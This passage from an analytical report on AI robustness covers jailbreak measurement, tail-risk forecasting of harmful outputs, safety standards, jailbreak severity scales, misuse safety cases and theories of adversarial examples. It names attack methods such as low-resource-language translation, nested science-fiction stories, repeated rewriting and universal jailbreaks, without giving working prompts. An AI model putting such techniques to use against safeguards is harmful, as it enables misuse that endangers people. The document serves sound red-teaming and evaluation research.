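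Sampling attackers instead of inputs would not make the calculation valid. None of the 405 people invited to attack Anthropic's prototype classifiers found a universal jailbreak. Even if all of them had tried, and had been a random sample of future attackers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of only 0.7% on the share of attackers who would succeed. But the people who answer a company's invitation are not a random sample of those who would misuse its model, and attackers are not independent, because one who succeeds can tell the rest.

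Safety ratings from ordinary use are a poor guide to safety under attack. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, compared the safety ratings of 39 models with their scores under jailbreak attack, and every model scored lower under attack.

Public programmes have often separated safety from security against adversaries. Qi and colleagues report that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded such research separately. Several of the standards below make the same division.

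### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Language models can fail on rare occasions even when nobody adapts an attack to them. Their output is partly random, so a prompt that is refused at first may produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model graded the answers, and even rare grading mistakes add up over so many attempts. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, flag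 at least one answer for 63% of questions even if every answer were harmless. The rise is probably real, but measuring its size accurately requires a grader that makes fewer than one such mistake in 10,000 answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a great deal of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced it by altering the model's internal activations so that harmful answers became common, then correcting for the alteration. If $P$ is the original model, $Q$ the altered one and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

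$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, then 500 answers will contain about 100 harmful ones. Counting each as 1/2,000 and dividing the total by 500 gives an estimated rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 for the original model, which would probably have produced none in 500 answers. On the benchmarks tested, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside testers often don't.

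These estimates concern prompts that a tester already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst prompt among a much larger number that nobody has tested. They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that it elicits the forbidden behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$

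$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set and extend the curve.

In a test set of 1,000 prompts, one in a hundred might have at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing a forbidden answer, and one in a thousand at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. Going from one in a hundred to one in a thousand multiplies the size of the exponent by two-thirds, from 6 to 4, and the formula applies the same factor to every further tenfold step. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a chance of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%. A developer whose tests had found no chance higher than one in ten thousand would learn that a wider release could include a prompt that produces a forbidden answer about once in sixty attempts.

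Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 prompts per substance written by a language model. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a wider set of tests of the worst prompt, 72% were, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to compute but covers only one of many ways to give a harmful answer. A smaller test that counted whole answers gave similarly accurate forecasts.

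A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten would be very useful to a company deciding how widely to release a model, but it would not support a certificate. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test sets, while popular assistants receive billions of prompts a day. A fit to ten prompts also depends heavily on which ten are sampled.

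The more basic limit is that the new prompts have to come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say that they studied attackers who do not adapt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, with no attempt at a jailbreak, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Someone who keeps the wordings that come closest to working will therefore find the most dangerous prompts much sooner than someone who sends prompts at random. The method predicts what happens as the number of users grows, but a developer still needs a separate argument about users who adapt their prompts to get a harmful answer.

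### What regulators accept in place of a measured rate

Since nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours, regulators have approved critical software on other grounds. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one useful case. He expects that standards will rarely require this because it is impractical in many other cases, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

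DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, assigns each program a level according to how bad its failure would be, and requires more checking at higher levels. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, but they do not have to show a failure rate. Tracing does not work for a neural network, because no particular weight implements the requirement to recognise a runway.

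The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed "learning assurance" in its guidance on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. An applicant must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test the finished network within and at the edges of that range. The guidance covers systems that assist a pilot or work alongside one, and leaves fuller autonomy for later. It treats adversarial inputs mainly as an information security issue, and the applicant must identify and reduce the threats that machine learning adds. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which they planned to limit at first to models that stop learning before they enter service. Statistical test results for these models stay relevant because the models no longer change.

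If an aviation system uses a small neural network, its developer can add evidence that ordinary software rarely has, such as the proofs about collision-avoidance networks. For larger networks, the engineer can use a runtime monitor with a verified backup and base the safety argument on this conventional software instead of the network.

Road vehicles have several overlapping standards:

| Standard | What it covers | Position on deliberate attacks |
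|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera that misreads a scene | Outside its scope; a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | How to apply the existing safety standards to components that use AI | Relies on the cybersecurity standard for malicious acts |
| UL 4600 (2020) | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | Expects the safety case to address security |

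An altered stop sign is not clearly covered by either the first standard or the cybersecurity standard, because the attacker chooses the input without breaking into the car, and the network works as its designers intended. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams could assign the case to neither. UL 4600 is better suited to covering it because it requires one argument about the whole vehicle. However, it sets no pass mark, so the result depends on the quality of the argument and on the assessor.

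In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a machine-learning system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specifies the camera.

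The program misses about one case in eight, which would be far too high a rate for an aircraft. It is acceptable here because a missed patient can be tested again a year later, and because many patients would otherwise not have been examined. The restricted setting also removes much of the need for robustness. A clinic's staff take the photograph with a known camera and feed it straight to the program, so an outsider has little opportunity to alter it and little to gain. A clinic that earned money from every referral might have a motive to alter photographs, and the trial provides no evidence on this. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists inputs crafted to evade a model among the threats that a manufacturer should consider.

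In each of these industries, a regulator can approve a learned system whose worst-case behaviour is poor, as long as its operating domain excludes the worst inputs or makes failure tolerable. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable domain, because its users may type anything.

### Rules and ratings for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act refers to adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure or screen job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article leaves details such as success rates and threat models to technical standards. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December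 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but does not state how many weaknesses the tests may find.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard in July 2026, lists publicly documented attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested, so the standard is achievable. A model that fails is open to attack by anyone who can search the internet, and a customer or regulator could reasonably refuse it on that ground alone. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes the standard as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes may still be insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example,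 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

Companies and governments also lack an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow set of cyber requests. When the model returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft five-level severity scale, from "informational" to "critical", with each level several times more serious than the one below.

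The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar draft in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four components, each of which an assessor scores from 0 to 3:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
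| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs very large spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain counts most. Assessors measure that gain against whatever else is available at the time, so the same jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

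A jailbreak can score very differently on different components. For example, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high for capability gain but low for ease of discovery, because AISI found them with access that no ordinary attacker has.

The Forum advises against relying on the ratings yet. *Explained* (Kumari) reports that the Forum will try version 1.0 of the scale on different jailbreaks and take comments until 21 December 2026. Once final, the scale should help companies decide what to repair first, as the established CVSS scores do for ordinary software security flaws. It rates only jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so a model without any serious ratings may be robust or may have had few skilled testers.

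### Safety cases that rest on tested defences

A safety case is the usual way to combine different kinds of evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. The developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a quantitative model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would stop and how much risk remains. After release, the developer keeps the risk estimate up to date and responds if it rises too far.

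Such an argument can depend heavily on how quickly the developer responds to jailbreaks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assistant without safeguards would lead to one disaster every 100 years, and the safeguards stop 95% of the people who would cause one. The expected interval rises to 2,000 years. Now suppose that four times a year somebody spreads a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless until the developer fixes it. If each fix takes three days, the safeguards are down for about 3% of the year, and the interval falls to about 1,200 years. If each takes thirty days, they are down for a third of the year, and the interval falls to less than 300 years. In this example, the speed of the response matters more than any further improvement in the safeguards, because even perfect ones would be useless for those 120 days.

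Supporters of this approach can point out that it requires no more evidence than other industries provide. For decades, regulators have let aircraft fly on software whose failure rate nobody measured, relying on careful development, layers of protection and in-service reports. A developer that has tested its safeguards rigorously, watches for misuse and can respond within days has evidence of the same general kind.

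The comparison with aviation leaves out important differences. Aviation engineers can say what each part of their software is for, and they change it slowly. They also learn from accidents that happen by chance, at a rate that reflects how common the underlying fault is. The 95% in the misuse example is largely a judgement, because nobody has the necessary data on would-be attackers. Monitoring helps only with the misuse it detects, so a year without detected misuse may mean that the safeguards worked or that the monitors missed something.

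A developer should not call the result a guarantee unless it includes an upper bound that holds for any attacker. The result can still be a good reason to release a model if the developer states the assumptions and what evidence would overturn them, and if society could absorb the likely harm and learn from it. The case for release is much weaker when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because even a fast patch would come too late.

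This kind of safety case also requires that someone can act when the evidence changes. The government and Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 and restore it with stronger classifiers because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A developer cannot do this once it has released a model's weights, so monitoring after release cannot support its safety case in the same way.

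## What a science of robustness would need

A safety case for an AI system still relies on judgement where an engineer in an older field would have a measurement or a tested theory. Better evidence would require threat models that fit real attackers, reliable counts of successful attacks, an explanation of why adversarial examples exist, forecasts that can be proved wrong, and institutions that test defences in public.

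### Threat models that fit real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers that presented resistance to small input changes as a security measure (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found none. Many of the papers mention a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

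They propose sorting attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
| A message or function | Spam that still advertises something, malware that still runs |
| An innocent appearance | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| The content of a particular original | An illegal stream of a boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
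| An exact likeness to the original | No convincing case found |

A defence against one kind of attack may not work against another. Mądry and colleagues' network for reading handwritten digits had withstood every attack that stayed within a limit on how much each pixel could change. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, and the network misread every altered picture. Drawing a straight line across a picture at a random angle also caused misreadings, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

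An attacker can submit ordinary inputs unchanged until the system gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this easier, so its value depends on how often attackers appear. If a defence lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 45 on attacked ones, it reduces total errors only when attackers supply more than $5/(5+45)$, or 10%, of the inputs. For one published defence, Gilmer and colleagues put this threshold at 7.1%. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly dissents, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them.

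Gilmer and colleagues cite a spam filter by Sculley and colleagues as a good example. Spammers were misspelling telltale words to get past filters, so Sculley's team built one that coped with misspellings. It still made mistakes, but it addressed a defined attack that people were actually using.

Language models make such definitions harder to write. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the field has moved to problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. By 2026 they had retitled the paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. One of their examples is making a model forget. Forgetting a picture is exactly defined for a small classifier: nobody could distinguish the model from one that had never trained on the picture. The developer of a language model wants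 it to forget how to make biological weapons but still know biology, and nobody can say exactly which knowledge belongs to which subject.

Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it documents a real vulnerability or tries to advance understanding. For the second purpose, they favour small, formal problems. This seems to contradict Gilmer and colleagues, because the pixel limit was such a problem and its solutions did not carry over to other attacks. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who cannot solve the formal problems are unlikely to solve vaguer ones. The most useful problems would address both concerns, with an exact definition and limits that a real attacker could not avoid. Some rules for AI agents come close, such as a rule against paying unapproved accounts. Whether a payment broke the rule is a matter of fact, and an attacker who wants the money cannot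 get it without breaking the rule.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), also criticises "narrow and artificial threat models". It notes that rain, fog and man-made changes to a scene disturb real images in ways the usual limits don't describe. It calls for languages in which engineers can combine absolute and statistical requirements. For example, a specification might require that a security assistant never disconnect a computer without approval and that it resolve 99% of routine tickets within an hour.

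### Counting successful attacks

Even with a good threat model, researchers need to know which attacks worked. Many early jailbreak papers counted an attack as a success if the reply contained no phrase such as "I cannot". *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 replies for how far each jailbreak had succeeded. Once their ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher on average than the raters did. Its ranking of the 17 jailbreak methods had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it ranked higher tended to be those that people ranked lower.

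Part of the reason is that a jailbreak can make a model less capable as well as more willing. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the replies were empty of useful content or incoherent. Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge whether a reply refuses and rate how specific and convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

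$$(1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}.$$

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0.375 to a reply that does not refuse and is rated 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. On average, its scores were within about 0.01 of the human scores, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

The choice of judge still makes a large difference to results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into rarely used languages had a success rate of 96.0% under phrase matching and 2.7% under a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed had only translated the request back into English. The judges differed in more than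 strictness. An attack that uses nested science-fiction stories had a success rate of 0% under a trained classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT-style judge.

Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting the request beat the science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points on one model. After they changed the search to allow each attack at most five replies, rewriting trailed by 50 points. A success rate therefore means little without the attacker's budget, which is one reason to prefer the risk-compute curves of Ehghaghi and colleagues.

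When judges disagree, human labels can help show which is right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The first had 400 replies, including refusals, and the second had 330 with no outright refusals. The best judge, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came next with 89.5% and 93.0%. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second set, and more than a third of the replies it classified as successful were failures.

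Agreement of 95% is not enough when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and a judge correctly flags all 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 failures. The 49 false successes raise the measured success rate from 2% to 6.9%. Even if no attempts succeeded, the measured rate would be 5%. The same judge would be adequate for a weak defence, because if 500 attempts succeeded, the measured rate would be 52.5% instead of 50%.

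Researchers can correct for a judge's known errors. If it reports a success rate $r$, recognises a share $s$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the true rate is

$$\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

With $r = 6.9\%$, $s = 100\%$ and $f = 5\%$, this gives 2%. But if $f$ is really 4%, the true rate is 3%, and if $f$ is 6%, it is 1%. To measure $f$ to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 failed attacks, but Mu's second set contains only 257. For a strong defence, it is easier to have people check every reply that the judge flags, as Nasr and colleagues did, along with a sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

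Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The three annotators who labelled the set of 400 replies agreed well but not completely, and Rando and colleagues note that someone without expertise cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. They also warn against using similar judges to build a defence and to test it. A filter that blocks everything the judge would flag gets a perfect score, even if the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

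### Three explanations of adversarial examples

Accurate counts show how vulnerable a system is, but not why. A developer who knew the cause could work out which changes would remove the weakness. At least three explanations have supporting evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute the vulnerability to the data. They argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the right label but that a small change can reverse, much like the 10,000 weak measurements in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. To test this, they altered pictures until a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the wrong class the network had given it. A picture that people would still recognise as a dog, for example, was now labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary ones correctly, so the alterations must have carried real information about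 cats that people could not see.

A geometric explanation of adversarial vulnerability needs only a few ordinary errors and many dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues cite their own earlier proof for an artificial high-dimensional dataset. As a simpler example, if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions and a classifier is wrong on one point in 100 million, its errors could all sit in one tiny patch, at an average distance of about 1.3 from the inputs. In 500 dimensions, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most about 0.25, however the errors are arranged, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. On their dataset, Gilmer and colleagues could reliably find errors even in a model with an error rate below one in 100 million. The trained networks were also about as robust as their error rates allowed, so making them much more robust would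 have required reducing those rates. Nobody has shown that real images behave this way.

The newest explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A network can represent many more features, such as "has fur" or "is French", than it has dimensions, if it lets their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off the strength of feature $j$, it gets

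$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. Only a few features are active in an ordinary input, so the sum stays small. But an attacker can shift many at once. If 100 other features each overlap with $j$ by 0.05 and the attacker moves each of them by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the reading for $j$ changes by 0.5, although $j$ itself has not changed.

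Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their small artificial networks, vulnerability rose in step with the number of features per dimension, but they hesitated to extend this finding to real models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition, using networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, because nobody has a way to directly set the amount of superposition in a real network.

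Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which each input number counts as evidence for exactly one class and the class with the largest total is correct. This let them recompute the right answer after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. The data contained no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe, but networks with too few dimensions for their classes were still vulnerable. The researchers could also calculate the best attack from a network's weights. Attacks found by ordinary search pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score about 0. As the feature arrangements of separately trained networks became more similar, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to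 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only possible cause. The explanations may also overlap, since correlations in the data influence which features a network stores close together. Gorton and Lewis can even account for the experiment with wrong labels, by supposing that the alterations activate mixtures of useful features. That experiment therefore cannot decide between the two accounts. Each would, however, predict something different if it were the whole explanation:

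| Explanation | Change that should make a network more robust | Change that should not help by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns in the data | Removing those patterns from the training data | More room for features, with the same data |
| Superposition | More room for features, with the same data | Cleaner data, if the features still overlap as much |
| High-dimensional geometry | Fewer ordinary errors | Either of the above, if the error rate stays the same |

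A decisive experiment would keep the data and the ordinary error rate fixed and vary only the overlap between features. Stevinson and colleagues came fairly close by narrowing one layer in image classifiers, and they found that attacks had the structure their theory predicts. But narrowing a layer can also make a network less accurate, and the geometric account also predicts that a less accurate network will be more vulnerable.

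### Forecasts that could fail

Researchers devised all three explanations after they had seen adversarial examples, and explaining a known result is easier than predicting a new one. Gorton and Lewis argue that correctly predicting a surprising result counts in favor of a hypothesis, even if a rival can explain the result later. Their hypothesis implied that a program designed to separate overlapping features would work better on robust versions of ResNet18 than on ordinary ones, and it did.

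That prediction was about existing networks. A developer deciding whether to train a new model needs a forecast of how robust it will be. Canale moved toward such a forecast by registering his method in advance, but he applied it to results from models that others had already trained.

A useful forecast would state the model's size and training method, the attack and its budget, the judge, and a range for the result. A developer might predict that a named attack limited to 1,000 attempts per request will succeed on 4% to 9% of a fixed set of requests. After training, an independent group would run the attack and publish the result. One forecast could be right by luck, so a series would be more informative. If a developer makes ten independent forecasts with 90% confidence in each, and five or fewer are right, the developer is almost certainly overconfident. Well-judged forecasts would do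 that badly in only about one in 600 such series.

Such a forecast covers only one specific attack, and adaptive attackers will try others. Developers would also have to forecast the outcome of open-ended tests, such as how many hours a skilled team will need to find a universal jailbreak. Those forecasts would be much less precise because they depend on human ingenuity, but closer to what a safety case needs.

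### The comparison with cryptography

Gleave's hope that defences can eventually succeed draws on cryptography, where researchers learned not to trust a scheme that only its designers had tested. In 1998 the US standards agency NIST accepted fifteen candidates for a new national cipher. Cryptographers around the world spent two years attacking them in public before NIST chose the one still in use. Long testing matters because weaknesses can appear late. SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, went unbroken for more than four years in a later NIST competition. In 2022, Castryck and Decru broke its smallest version with about an hour of computing on a single processor core.

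Machine-learning researchers could copy much of this. VNN-COMP is already a public competition for verifiers, and *Science of Safe AI* calls for more competitions and shared benchmarks covering different kinds of safety problem. A competition for safeguards could freeze several complete systems, let anyone attack them for a year with full knowledge of their design, and publish both the successful and the failed attacks.

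Other parts of the comparison with cryptography fail. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have studied for decades without finding a fast solution. No widely used safeguard for language models has such a proof. Cryptography also gives the defender a great advantage in computing power. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost nothing to the work of encryption. In Howe and colleagues' spam experiments, by contrast, extra compute on both sides favoured the attacker at any given model size.

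AI companies also replace their leading models within months, so no model will be in service long enough to earn trust by withstanding years of attack. The cipher that NIST chose, by contrast, has stayed the same for a quarter of a century. A method for building safeguards could last that long, but researchers would have to show that its strength carries over from one model to the next, which would again require a tested theory.

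Public testing also requires access. Rando and colleagues complain that companies change their models without announcing it, so researchers cannot tell whether an attack stopped working because the defence was sound or because the company patched that one attack. They warn that secrecy, though it may stop some attackers, also prevents the careful study that would reveal deeper faults. A company could keep dated, unchanging versions of its models available to approved researchers and let them see each filter's decisions. OpenAI gave AISI much of this access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but one government institute cannot replace a research community.

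Publishing results is harder than in cryptography, where researchers usually attack a candidate before anyone depends on it. A working jailbreak for a deployed model can do harm the day it appears. Researchers can give the company time to respond and still publish the success rate, the effort required and the failed attempts. They can also save the model's replies so that others can rescore them with a better judge. Souly and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing test questions that anyone with an internet connection could answer within an hour. This makes the answers safe to publish, but the questions cannot test whether a model would give an expert something new.

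*Science of Safe AI* argues that governments should pay for this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. This argument was reasonable in 2025. Companies now have stronger commercial reasons to prevent jailbreaks, but they still gain little from publishing their failures or from research that helps their competitors just as much.

### Robustness without general laws

Robustness may never become a science in this sense. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observes that ordinary security engineers also deal with subtle, unpredictable bugs in large programs that are hard to understand, and it recommends extending their practices to machine learning. That approach does not depend on a general law of robustness. Gilmer and colleagues point out that hand-written programs and people can be fooled too. They see adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's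 law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people start optimising for it. On this view, attackers and defenders of AI systems will keep adapting to each other, as spammers and the makers of spam filters have, and a theory of today's attacks will be little help in understanding tomorrow's.

Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. Canale's estimates of how defence compute grows vary by task and apply to only one training method. The universal law of robustness is a theorem, but its predictions for real images are too uncertain to guide a developer. The best evidence against them is the work on superposition, in which a calculation from a network's weights correctly predicted the form of the attacks, though so far the calculation has been most exact in artificial networks. Stronger evidence would be a rule found with one training method that correctly predicts how well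 models trained with another method resist attacks invented later.

If the sceptics are right, researchers still need realistic threat models and accurate counts to tell whether attackers or defenders are ahead. They would have less reason to work on explanations and long-range forecasts. Even without general laws, some kinds of attack could be stopped for good. Software engineers, for example, have no general theory of attackers, but they can prevent SQL injection completely.
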